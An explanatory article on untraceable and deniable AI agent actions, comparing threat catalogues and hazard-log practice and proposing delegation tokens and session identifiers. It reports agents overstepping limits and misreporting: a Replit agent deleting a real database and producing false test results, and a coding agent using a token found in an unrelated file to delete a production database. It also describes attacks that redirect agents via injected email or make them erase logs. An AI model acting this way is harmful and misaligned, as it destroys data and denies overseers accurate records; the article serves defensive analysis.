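# Repudiation and Untraceable AI Agent Actions in Hazard Logs and Incident Analysis

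## Hazard logs, AI agents and records of action

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that plans the steps of a task and carries them out through other software. Agents query databases, send emails, edit files and make payments through accounts that an organisation has set up for them. Someone may later need to know which agent deleted a file, who authorised the deletion and what led to it, but sometimes no reliable record exists.

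In security, repudiation means that a party can deny an action because no record proves otherwise. Untraceability means that nobody can follow an action back to its author and cause, whether or not anyone denies it. *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to agents from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists the two as one threat. Missing records also matter to safety teams, who list the ways a system could do harm and the measures that should prevent each one, and who need evidence that those measures work. For a system of agents, much of that evidence is records of what the agents did.

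### One tool call from request to effect

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes agents as AI systems that accomplish tasks by "autonomously interacting with the world". An agent includes a model and scaffolding, which is ordinary code that assembles the model's prompts, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. A tool is any outside software the agent can use, such as a browser or a database, and a tool call is one request to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 for one connection standard, the Model Context Protocol. A growing share of these tools take actions.

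Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes how a model calls tools. Suppose an employee types a request to remove one customer's duplicate entries. The application sends the model this text, a list of the available tools and the input format for each. The model replies with a structured request containing the name of a tool and a set of arguments, such as a delete command and a customer number. The database has not changed at this point, because the model "never runs anything on its own". The application's code reads the request, logs in to the database, runs the command and sends the outcome back to the model as new input. The model then either requests another tool call or writes its final answer. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic's own servers run the code, and the application receives an account of what ran and the result.

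Each stage of an AI agent's action can leave a record, though different parties may hold these records. The application can save the model's inputs and outputs, as well as its reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action) if the provider makes that text available. The code that runs the tool can keep a tool log with the arguments, the result and any error. The database can keep an account log of which login ran which command and when. An agent's execution trace is the ordered record of its inputs, outputs and tool calls during a task.

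Ezell and colleagues want separate logs from each component, including the scaffolding. In one of their examples, a programming agent fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding doesn't show it all the error messages. An investigator who had only the model's outputs would probably blame the model.

How much of this an organisation actually keeps depends on its settings. OpenTelemetry is an open project that publishes common formats for monitoring data, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent's identifier, name and version. OpenTelemetry also defines fields for a tool call's arguments and result. But the conventions make the model's inputs, outputs and system instructions optional, so that a developer has to switch them on, and they carry a warning that this content is likely to include personal data. An application can therefore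 follow the format and still end up with a trace that shows an agent ran, with which model and at what length, and nothing of what it read or wrote. (The conventions had the status "development", and OpenTelemetry has since moved them to a repository of their own, so details may change.)

### Hazards and the log that tracks them

Safety engineers begin with losses. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to the hazard analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a loss as harm to anything the people involved value, such as life, equipment, a mission or sensitive information. A hazard is a system state or event that can lead to a loss, though the handbook counts only states that will lead to one when conditions outside the system are at their worst. The release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant is a hazard, but whether anyone dies also depends on the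 wind and the distance to the nearest town, which the plant's engineers don't control.

Leveson and Thomas also warn against confusing a hazard with its causes. In their aircraft example, the hazard is that an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Brake failure is one cause, but the hazard can also occur when the brakes work. Similarly, an AI agent misreading a request is one of several possible causes of the hazard that the system deletes live records without authority.

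A safety team uses a hazard log to track hazards and their mitigations, which are measures intended to remove a hazard or lower its risk. ASEMS's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure from the UK Ministry of Defence, defines the log as a continually updated record of a system's hazards, accidents and accident sequences. It describes the name as somewhat misleading, since the log also holds risk evaluations, controls and the justification for accepting the remaining risk. Each control has an owner, such as a contractor for a design change or the user for an operating procedure. Everyone can read the log, but only one administrator can edit it.

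Closure is the decision, based on evidence, that a hazard needs no further work for now. Under the ASEMS procedure, a hazard normally stays "open" until the team has confirmed that every mitigation is satisfactorily complete. This can take a long time because a mitigation may depend on an operating procedure that nobody writes until years into the design work. ASEMS's *Hazard Log*, a shorter summary of the same practice, suggests a status field to separate newly opened entries from those awaiting confirmation. Closed hazards stay in the log. The administrator marks each with a status, for example "not considered credible", and adds the justification.

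The Ministry of Defence says these records should show which decisions people took, when and why. Because a court might read them, they should also be "accurate, attributable, up to date and complete". People who write about a system have to meet that standard. When the system consists of agents, some of the evidence behind a log entry comes from the agents' own execution traces, which may fall well short of that standard.

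### Attacks, losses and the control loop

OWASP's catalogue belongs to a different tradition, threat modelling, in which an analyst looks at a system as an adversary would. The analyst asks what can go wrong, what to do about it and whether the defence was good enough. The problems the analyst finds tend to be attacks, such as planting instructions in a document that the agent will read or stealing the agent's credentials.

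Hazard analysis starts from losses and works back to their possible causes, malicious or not. One of the handbook's cases involves no attacker and no broken part. During a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. An antenna was in the way, so the software, as designed, launched a different missile from a better position, and that missile was live. A search for adversaries would have found nothing, but an analyst who began with "live missile fired at friendly aircraft" might have identified the rule that allowed the software to switch missiles. The concept of untraceability comes from the threat catalogues, but a missing record hampers the investigation of an innocent mistake as much as that of an attack.

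Leveson and Thomas describe systems as control loops. A controller acts on a process and uses feedback to update its model of the process and choose the next action. Without feedback, the model gradually becomes inaccurate. Their handbook describes a flight simulator in Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking. The simulator did not reproduce the slight downward pitch that pilots feel when a real aircraft stops, so they braked longer and harder than necessary. A controller can be a program, a pilot or an organisation. A safety team that oversees agents is also a controller, and the agents' records are a large part of its feedback.

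### An invented company

In a hypothetical company, thirty staff members send requests to a coordinating agent, which breaks the work into subtasks and assigns them to twelve database agents. All twelve log in through one service account, a login for software rather than a person. OWASP cautions that such accounts may lack the session-by-session oversight that ordinary user logins have.

The company's safety team has opened an entry in its hazard log:

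| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent system deletes live records without authority |
| Possible losses | Customer data, and the services that depend on it |
| Mitigation: approval | A human approves each deletion before an agent carries it out |
| Mitigation: restricted credentials | The agents' credentials work only on a test database |
| Status | Open; the team has yet to confirm the mitigations |

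One morning, 600 customer records vanish from the live database. The database's account log shows that the service account ran a delete command on the customer table at 10:42, removing 600 rows. The credentials therefore worked on the live database, regardless of what was recorded about them in the hazard log. The team still has to find out what happened, which agent did it, on whose authority, and why.

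### What happened, which agent, on whose authority, and why

The line in the account log is fairly good because it records what happened, but many log lines are worse. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a log that records a call to a database but omits the query's arguments and the data that came back. An auditor can see that a call took place but cannot reconstruct what it did. Because a log can list every action and still be of little use, Nian and colleagues measure the coverage of actions separately from the detail that survives about each one.

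The account log doesn't show which agent did it, because twelve agents share the login. If each database agent keeps an execution trace with its own identifier, the team can look for the one that issued a matching command at 10:42, provided the traces' clocks and identifiers allow a match. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping such trails coherent across agents. In this company, that means the people who run the coordinating agent.

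Even if the traces point to the seventh database agent, any of thirty people could have been behind the request. The person or organisation on whose authority an action takes place is its principal, and the sequence of people and agents through which that authority passed is the delegation chain. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who requests a task, the agent that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. A valid login shows that the service account had access to the database, but not that anyone with the right to order this deletion did so. Authority also has limits. A clerk may have asked to delete one customer's duplicates, and a manager may have approved exactly that, without either of them authorising the loss of 600 records.

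*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how accountability can become unclear with only two agents, when one asks the other to delete a file. It recommends logging each exchange between agents with the caller's identity, the task description, the authorisation token, the time and the outcome. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the log records the agent that called an outside service but not the agent that started the task. OpenTelemetry's format would not fix this by itself, because its attributes for invoking an agent identify the agent and the conversation but not the principal.

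Finding out why the deletion happened is even harder. The coordinating agent may have garbled a reasonable request, a database agent may have read a customer's note as an instruction, or the scaffolding may have dropped the condition that limited the command to one customer. Each of these needs a different fix, but all of them could leave the same line in the account log. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that in general nobody can faithfully reconstruct an agent's reasoning from saved computational state, so a developer who wants a record of it has to capture it at the time. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers log reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a set of design patterns for agent software, includes an audit trail that covers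 both what the agent did and why.

A reasoning trace is probably the best evidence available on this point, but Ezell and colleagues note that the text is not always faithful to the process that produced the action. If the seventh agent's trace contains the sentence "the user has confirmed the deletion", the team has learned only that the model wrote that sentence. The team would need to check the approval records to find out whether a user confirmed the deletion.

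The team lacks provenance, a record of who or what caused an action, with which inputs and on what authority. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) attributes the reluctance of users and regulators to grant agents consequential powers partly to a lack of provenance. Nian and colleagues divide the subject differently, asking what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Their question about responsibility covers the whole chain from user to tool. For the invented company, it helps to treat the agent and the principal separately, because different gaps in the record hide them. The shared service account hides which of twelve agents ran the command. Giving each agent its own login would fix that, but the team would still not know which of thirty people, if any, had asked for the command.

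## What threat catalogues say about untraceable agent actions

### Repudiation in STRIDE

Security analysts were looking for deniable actions long before AI agents existed. Microsoft developed STRIDE, a checklist named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst checks each part of a design for all six. Checking for repudiation means asking whether someone could do something and later deny it. If three shop assistants share one till login, any of them can refund a friend's purchase and deny it afterwards, and the shop can't prove otherwise.

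LINDDUN, a similar checklist for privacy, counts non-repudiation as a threat (Huang, 2025, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*), presumably because a record that nobody can deny may harm the person it describes. A log that proves which employee asked an agent for what is therefore a safeguard on one checklist and a threat on the other. A team that uses both has to decide how much the log should reveal, and to whom.

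According to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*, STRIDE works best when a system's components behave predictably and have clearly defined roles. Huang considers it a good starting point for agents, but thinks it is weak on autonomous behaviour and does not explicitly cover interactions between agents.

When an agent acts, the denials that matter come from people, because nobody can discipline or sue an agent. A clerk might say they asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, while the developer says the agent followed its instructions. Often nobody denies anything, because nobody knows what happened. A threat category defined by denial doesn't describe those cases well, which may be why OWASP's catalogue for agents pairs repudiation with untraceability.

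### Entry T8

The current version of OWASP's catalogue, 1.1, numbers its threats from T1 to T17. T8, "Repudiation & Untraceability", covers agents' actions that nobody can trace or account for because the logging is insufficient or the agent's decision-making is opaque. OWASP says these lead to compliance violations, security gaps and "operational blind spots" in fields such as finance and healthcare.

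OWASP groups T8 with the threats that arise when an agent decides which steps to take. The grouping makes sense because an agent's steps are harder to reconstruct without a log. With an ordinary program, an investigator who has no log can still work out much of what it did by reading the source code. When a model chooses the steps as it goes, often along several parallel paths, the code doesn't specify most of them, so the investigator depends on the log.

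The catalogue illustrates T8 with three general scenarios and three examples from particular systems. One of the examples involves an enterprise copilot, an assistant that can access an employee's emails, files and calendar, as well as internal systems such as the customer database. An attacker sends the employee an email containing instructions for the copilot (indirect prompt injection), and the copilot carries them out. Because the company has not logged the copilot's actions, it cannot detect the attack or investigate it afterwards.

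| OWASP's case | What happens | State of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | An attacker exploits flaws in the logging to hide unauthorised payments | Manipulated |
| Security system | An attacker triggers an agent's actions in ways that leave little in the log | Never adequate |
| Regulated industry | Logging fails systematically, so nobody can verify compliance | Never adequate |
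| Enterprise copilot | An attacker's email redirects the copilot | Never written |
| Home security cameras | An attacker erases the log of a break-in | Deleted |
| Expense claims | An attacker uses prompt injection to make a logging agent remove fraudulent payments | Deleted |

OWASP recommends comprehensive logging, cryptographic verification, real-time monitoring and "enriched metadata", but doesn't specify which metadata. It also recommends that logs be signed and immutable. A more detailed playbook also recommends logging each time a human overrides an agent's recommendation and looking for patterns in who does it. It adds that organisations should flag high-risk decisions that a reviewer first refuses and someone later approves under suspicious conditions.

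### Missing records and manipulated records

T8 covers two different failures. In some cases an adequate record never existed, and in others somebody removed or distorted it. The regulated company's case is the only one without an attacker, although OWASP's name for it, "Compliance Violation Concealment", suggests that someone was hiding something.

Whether the system ever made an adequate record of the action, however, is a better way to tell the two failures apart than whether an attacker was present. The copilot's attacker didn't touch any logs. The company had never kept them, so an innocent mistake by the copilot would have been just as hard to trace. The attacker who evades the security system also relies on a weakness that was already there.

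A safety analyst has to separate these failures because they affect the remaining evidence differently. Suppose that the invented company's database agents keep execution traces without the arguments of their tool calls. The arguments will be missing from every call, including those made on the morning when 600 customer records vanished. The lines that remain are still true, and the team knows what is missing. Now suppose that someone with access to the traces has moved the delete command from the seventh agent's trace to the fourth's. The team would find the command there, blame the fourth agent and perhaps spend a week rewriting its prompt, while the seventh agent, which deleted the records, keeps running.

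Teams also detect the two failures in different ways. A team can find most inadequate logging by having an agent delete a dummy record, then checking whether the log identifies the agent, the person who requested the deletion and the command. Passing this test is good evidence about logging under normal conditions, but almost no evidence about manipulation, because an attacker would tamper with the log later.

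Incomplete logs and logs that can be altered or deleted need different remedies. Signing a log doesn't help identify a principal that was never recorded, and more detailed logging is of little use if the agent can delete the log. OWASP puts both kinds of remedy into one short list, so a team could buy a product that signs its logs and consider T8 dealt with, even though its logs lack the information an investigator needs. It would be safer to enter missing information and tampering in a hazard log as separate causes with separate mitigations, and probably separate owners, since the developers control what the software records and the administrators control who can change it.

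### Untraceable actions elsewhere in OWASP's list

Several other entries can produce untraceable actions. Under T9, identity spoofing, an attacker exploits weak authentication to act as another user, who then appears liable. The log may be complete and unaltered but still identify the wrong person. In OWASP's copilot example for T9, an injected instruction makes an employee's copilot corrupt customer records, and the system attributes every change to the employee. In another scenario, an attacker finds an enterprise agent's access token in misconfigured cloud storage, and services treat the attacker as the agent until someone revokes or replaces the token.

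T3, privilege compromise, includes a "shadow agent" scenario, in which an attacker exploits weak access controls to create an agent that inherits legitimate credentials. A team that looked up the credentials would find a proper entry, but the agent that used them isn't on any list. T11, which concerns dangerous generated code, includes a scenario in which an attacker manipulates an agent into writing scripts for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud infrastructure from text files. The scripts contain hidden commands that extract secrets and switch off logging, so the attacker doesn't need to falsify later records because they are never created.

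When many agents work together, the cause of an action can lie several agents away from the one that took it. T13 covers rogue agents, which operate outside normal monitoring. In one scenario, a rogue agent routes a fraudulent payment through several low-privilege agents, and the fragmented approvals let the payment bypass manual verification. The log of the agent that gave final approval would probably show only that it relied on information from another agent. In another scenario, a compromised agent plants malicious logic in its output, and other agents pick it up when they use that output.

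T16 concerns the protocols agents use to communicate. OWASP describes a malicious agent that exploits missing checks in the exchange of consent, so that a sensitive action such as a deletion is approved automatically without any user intending it. The invented company's hazard log relies on a human approving each deletion. If an agent can generate that approval, the approval record is no longer evidence that a human was involved.

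The catalogue also contains a real incident that fits T8, but OWASP files it under supply chain attacks. A coding agent from the software company Replit invented a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. OWASP blames insufficient separation between test and live environments, tools that ran without a sandbox, and unvalidated prompts. The incident differs from all six T8 cases because no attacker took part and the agent itself generated the misleading record. A team that looks only at T8 could conclude that records are falsified only when there is an attacker.

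OWASP also relies on records in its mitigations for other threats. It recommends snapshots of an agent's memory for forensic analysis under T1, logs of tool calls for post-incident review under T2, audits of privileged operations under T3 and logs of all communication between agents under T16. If the records are inadequate, these mitigations fail as well, so T8 deserves more weight than it would as just one of seventeen entries.

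### How other catalogues divide the subject

OWASP (2025) also publishes a shorter list of what it describes as the most critical security risks, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*. Repudiation is not a separate item on it. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the project's leaders, covers all ten items, from goal hijacking to rogue agents. Logging with provenance appears only among the general measures for detecting attacks. The Replit incident is now the example for rogue agents.

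The third item, identity and privilege abuse, still covers part of the subject. *OWASP ASI03*, a summary of that item by the security vendor PointGuard AI, describes an "attribution gap" in which an agent acts without a distinct identity. Auth0, which sells login software, explains that this happens when developers let an agent use a person's credentials or reuse access tokens from an earlier session. But an agent with its own identity can still leave no record of what it did. A team could work through the whole Top 10 without asking whether its agents' logs are adequate.

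OWASP's Top 10 has no item for untraceable agent actions, but version 0.8 of its AIVSS, a system for scoring the risks of agents, lists "Agent Untraceability" as the ninth of ten core risks. The omission from the Top 10 therefore seems weak evidence that OWASP considers the problem minor.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published Huang's framework, MAESTRO. It divides a system of agents into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the marketplace where agents meet users, and lists threats for each. Repudiation belongs to the top layer. Huang defines it as agents denying actions they performed, which causes trouble because the actions are difficult to trace back to an agent. This is close to STRIDE's concept, with the agent in place of the dishonest person. Two layers down, among the threats to monitoring, Huang lists attackers who compromise the monitoring tools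 or feed them false data to hide incidents. MAESTRO thus separates manipulated records from deniable actions better than T8 does. However, the monitoring layer has no entry for a developer who never switched logging on, a failure that is quite possibly more common than tampering. Huang does include the leakage of sensitive data through logs and dashboards, so the logging that addresses T8 can make another threat worse.

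*Agentic AI Security* (Novack, 2025), also published by the Alliance, adds two categories to STRIDE, "Lack of Accountability" and "Misunderstanding". The first covers actions without clear governance or ownership, which make it hard to determine who is responsible when something goes wrong. This is broader than traceability, since the invented company could identify the seventh database agent within a minute and still find that no department had taken charge of it. Novack assigns 7 of 25 OWASP threats to the two new categories and counts a lack of accountability among the problems that need entirely new controls, but the article's table of such controls contains none specifically for it. The article recommends explainability as the core of governance, and Novack works for Aiceberg, which sells software for explaining AI decisions.

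Most of these lists concentrate on attackers. MITRE ATLAS, for example, is a public knowledge base of techniques for attacking AI systems. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the catalogue's list of threats to multi-agent systems. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) found that the guide covers many attack vectors but leaves gaps in modelling failures such as unsafe escalation through delegation and covert coordination that emerges among agents.

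### Guidance from five governments

In 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance on agentic AI with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend OWASP's work and ATLAS for threat modelling, but warn that ATLAS and OWASP's separate list for language models focus on model weaknesses and may miss attacks that only agents make possible.

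The guidance treats accountability as one of five groups of risk, alongside privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, and structure. In its main example, several agents jointly approve payments or update records, and the outcome is wrong even though no attacker is involved. One agent plans, another retrieves information and a third carries out the action, each with a limited view of the task. The logs are fragmented and the reasoning is opaque, so the organisation can't determine which component or design choice caused the error.

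The agencies give several reasons why such cases are hard to investigate. Agents may start secondary tasks or create further agents that operators can't see. Tools may act outside the monitored part of the system. Models are partly random and their inputs vary, so the same prompt can lead to different actions, and an investigator can't count on reproducing an incident by running the task again. Long reasoning traces and large inputs also produce huge logs, much of which is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight. This complicates OWASP's advice to log comprehensively, since a log is of little practical use if nobody can find the decisive line in it.

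Two of the agencies' other scenarios show how records can mislead or be deleted. In the first, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action, which delays detection. In the second, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch on all devices and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group.

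For the second case, the agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that the system hold any request to delete logs until a human reviews and approves it. For fragmented records, they recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents, and a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys for each agent. They also want several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs. These measures are more specific than OWASP's for T8, and easier to match to the failures they address.

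The agencies also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the hazard analysis method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, for examining a system of agents, and its companion, Causal Analysis using System Theory, for investigating incidents. They expect many risks to come from interactions between components, and note that logs kept separately by each component rarely give a full view of the system.

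### No threshold, retention period or particular loss

A safety team would struggle to decide from any of these entries whether its own records are good enough. T8 depends on the word "insufficient", and the remedy is "comprehensive" logging, but neither term comes with a measure. The invented company's account log gives the time, login, command and number of rows for every deletion, and two analysts citing T8 could disagree about whether that is sufficient. A measurable version might set the share of deletions for which the log must identify the person who asked. Nian and colleagues' measure of how many actions a log covers would be a start.

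The entries also don't specify how long to keep the records. OWASP recommends immutable logs, but a company that keeps an immutable log for only seven days can't consult it when a customer complains after a month. The catalogue's explicit advice on retention is to keep less of agents' memory, to limit what an attacker can manipulate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest storage-efficient logging that doesn't lose "critical information", but they don't define what that includes.

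T8 also doesn't identify a particular loss. Leveson and Thomas define a loss as harm to something people value, and a blind spot is not in itself such a harm. It matters because of the hazards it hides and the mitigations it leaves unproven. T8 applies equally to an agent that books meeting rooms and one that pays suppliers, though an untraceable payment might ruin the company while an untraceable booking hardly matters. A team that copies T8 into its hazard log unchanged would have an entry with no accident attached and no obvious way to close it.

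The catalogues are deliberately general. OWASP follows no specific methodology because, it says, methodologies can deter newcomers from understanding new threats. It tells practitioners to choose one that suits their organisation, and calls the Top 10 a "clear starting point". Huang tells users of MAESTRO to tailor the threats to their own system. The five governments' agencies ask organisations to fit the advice to their existing security model and appetite for risk.

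OWASP had good reason to leave numbers out of T8, which has to cover a home camera, an office copilot and an expense system. A single retention period for all three would be arbitrary. But OWASP could still have told every team to set a retention period, name the hazards that depend on each record and decide what share of untraceable actions it would tolerate, without supplying the answers. Instead, each team has to work out for itself which requirements T8 implies.

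## How delegated and shared identities hide who acted

### One deletion, four hops

Suppose a clerk in the invented company asked the coordinating agent to remove one customer's duplicate entries, and that request led to the 600 missing records. The request passed through four hops, each to a different system, before any records disappeared.

| Hop | What the receiving system logs | What is missing from that log |
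|---|---|---|
| Clerk to coordinating agent | The clerk's login, the session and the text of the request | Nothing yet |
| Coordinating agent to database agent | The coordinating agent as the caller, and the subtask it wrote | The clerk's name and original wording |
| Database agent to service account | A login with the shared password, from the server that runs all twelve agents | Which agent wanted the login |
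| Service account to database | The account, the time, the command and the number of rows | Everything before the login |

All these entries are true, but each system identifies only its immediate caller, so the recorded name changes at each hop. The clerk's name is in the first log, the damaging command is in the last, and nothing connects the two.

The second hop loses a name and can also lose part of the request. The coordinating agent rewrites the request as a subtask, and if it leaves out the word "duplicate", the database agent's log will show that the database agent did exactly as instructed. At the third hop, many applications keep a few database logins open and run every agent's commands through them, because logging in each time is slow. In that case, even the login time doesn't help identify which agent sent a command.

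### From 360 possible pairs to one

If a log line identifies only the service account, any of thirty people could have acted through any of twelve database agents, which leaves 30 × 12 = 360 possible pairs of person and agent. Some kinds of additional information reduce that number far more than others.

| What the investigators have | Possible pairs of person and agent |
|---|---|
| The shared account's name | 30 × 12 = 360 |
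| A separate login for each agent | 30 × 1 = 30 |
| The person's name, but not the agent's | 1 × 12 = 12 |
| The shared account's name, and timestamps that show four active sessions | 4 |
| A session identifier carried through every hop | 1 |

The table's count of four is based on one person and one database agent for each session active at 10:42. If the coordinating agent had split every session among three database agents, 4 × 3 = 12 person-agent pairs would remain. With twenty active sessions, matching timestamps would leave at least twenty pairs. If the clocks on two servers differ by a minute, the correct session might not be among the candidates.

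A session identifier can link a command to the clerk's session however busy the system is. The application creates a unique identifier when the session starts, each component passes it on with the request, and the last component records it next to the command. Ordinary code should copy the identifier, since a model might drop or garble it when repeating it in its output. If each session uses several database agents, each agent's subtask also needs its own identifier.

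All these figures assume that the command came from inside the system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that attackers can steal secret keys left unchanged for long periods or shared among several agents. Anyone who had copied the service account's password could have sent the same command, and that person wouldn't be in any of the 360 pairs.

### Impersonation and delegation

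OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a person authorise one piece of software to use another without sharing a password. The authorised software receives a token, a small piece of data that it presents with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, lets software trade one token for another, and the new token may have either of two meanings.

An agent impersonating the clerk receives some or all of the clerk's rights and appears to the database as the clerk. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the agent and the clerk it acts for.

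Impersonation can mislead an investigator more than a shared account does. If an agent deletes records through a shared service account, all thirty members of staff can deny having ordered the deletion, but the team can at least see that the log doesn't identify a person. The log looks complete when the agent acts under a clerk's name instead, and a clerk who asked only for duplicates to be removed may be unable to show that the agent chose the other records. OWASP's T9 covers attackers who cause this kind of false attribution, but a company can also cause it with an ordinary configuration choice.

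To obtain a delegation token, the database agent sends two tokens to the company's authorization server, which issues tokens. The subject token represents the clerk, and the actor token represents the agent. The server checks both and may issue a new token, which it can restrict to one service and a limited set of actions. The actor token is optional, but without it a successful request can only produce an impersonation token. Even when the agent sends both, the server's policy determines whether the new token identifies both parties.

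If the invented company replaced its shared password with such tokens, the contents of one might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://customer-db.company.example",
  "sub": "clerk17@company.example",
  "scope": "customers:delete",
  "act": {
    "sub": "database-agent-7",
    "act": {
      "sub": "coordinating-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first two lines identify the issuer and the service that should accept the token. The `sub` field identifies the subject, the clerk. The outer `act` field identifies the current actor, database agent 7, and the nested `act` field identifies an earlier actor, the coordinating agent. A longer chain would have more nested `act` fields, with the earliest actor in the innermost one. If the database tool logged all of this, the investigators would be left with one pair.

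If the company's server signs its tokens and the team trusts the server, the token's nested fields are good evidence that the server recorded this chain when it issued the token. But the coordinating agent hasn't signed its own entry, so a faulty or compromised server could record a false chain. The token also doesn't contain the clerk's request or the coordinating agent's subtask. Its permission to delete customer records covers both one customer's duplicates and 600 other people's records.

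The specification also requires a service to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request, because earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". If the company learned that its coordinating agent was compromised, a database tool that followed this rule could not refuse a request merely because that agent appeared as an earlier actor.

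Tokens are also short-lived. One in the specification's examples is valid for a minute, and if no system copies the actor fields into a log, the chain disappears with the token. Jones and colleagues define each exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so an investigator tracing the exchanges probably needs the authorization server's log, and would still have to establish whether anyone could have altered it.

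### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells reservation and payment software to car rental businesses. Unlike the agents in the invented company, which used the account they were supposed to use, this agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. PocketOS's founder described the incident a day later on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and the hosting provider, Railway, published its own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The entry in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing dates the incident to 24 April, which matches Crane's post.

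The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, it found a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume. In a file unrelated to the task, it found a token for Railway's API that PocketOS had created to manage web domains. The token also allowed deletions, and the agent used it to delete the production database with a single request.

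Both accounts reproduce the same request, which contains a token, the delete command and the volume's identifier, but nothing about an agent, a task or a person. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's interface treated the request exactly as it would a command from a developer or an automated deployment script.

Railway's *Audit Logs* documentation lists the fields in each log entry, including the event type, time, project, environment, details of the change and actor. The actor can be a user, Railway's staff or Railway's automated systems, but there is no type for an agent or a token. If the same three types applied in April, "user" fits best, so the log entry for the deletion presumably listed the owner of the account behind the token as the actor. In effect, the agent impersonated that person, although nobody had set up impersonation.

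Such an entry could establish what happened and when. It would attribute the action to a PocketOS account, but the most it could show about authority is that the account had permission to delete volumes. It couldn't show that the token was meant for web domains, that an agent had taken it from a file, or that nobody had asked for a deletion.

Other providers record somewhat more. Webflow's *Workspace audit log event types* defines an actor as either a person or a token, and a token's entry includes its authorisation identifier and its name, if it has one. Modal's *Audit Logs* distinguishes users from "service users" and from software with an OAuth grant. A log like Webflow's might have shown that a token with a name such as "domains" deleted a database, which would have been a strong clue but wouldn't have identified the agent.

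Crane could identify the agent because PocketOS itself had the record of the agent's session. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the rules it had broken. The post relies heavily on this answer, which Crane calls a confession and "the agent on the record". Those descriptions give the answer too much credit, because the model generated it after the event, in response to a question that assumed it had done wrong. Some of its statements are easy to check against the session, such as that nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent also said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, which is plausible, but no record of its actions could confirm that guess.

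Crane's account also needs checking against Railway's on other points:

| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token permissions | Railway's tokens have no scopes, and each is "effectively root" | Four levels of access existed, but this token had the broadest |
| Backups | They disappeared with the volume | The deletion made them look unavailable; Railway also keeps separate disaster backups off site |
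| Data | PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup | Railway later recovered the database with all the customer's data |

Crane wrote about thirty hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover anything, so the last disagreement is mostly due to timing. On permissions, Railway's account is more specific, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Both authors had a commercial interest in how the incident was portrayed. But neither disputes the points that matter most for traceability: the agent found the token, the token was valid, and Railway's interface could not identify who was using it.

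### How common shared and borrowed identities are

In several surveys, organisations reported how their agents log in. Most of the sponsors sell products that address the problem, and the answers are self-assessments, so the surveys are better evidence of how organisations set up their agents than of whether those organisations could trace an incident.

The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 (Baron, 2026, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*). Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Asked how an agent's identity typically appears when it acts, 43% of respondents chose a shared or generic service account, 31% a human user's identity and 36% a dedicated identity for the agent. With the other options included, the figures total far more than 100%, so many organisations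 evidently use several methods, and the 43% is the share with at least some agents on shared accounts. All twelve agents in the invented company use shared accounts.

The most quoted result from this survey is weaker than it sounds. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a press release, reports that 68% can't "clearly" separate agents' actions from people's. According to Baron, that figure includes every respondent who didn't say they could do so "very clearly", so some of them can presumably do it fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to "the underlying context or initiator", though only 25% agreed strongly.

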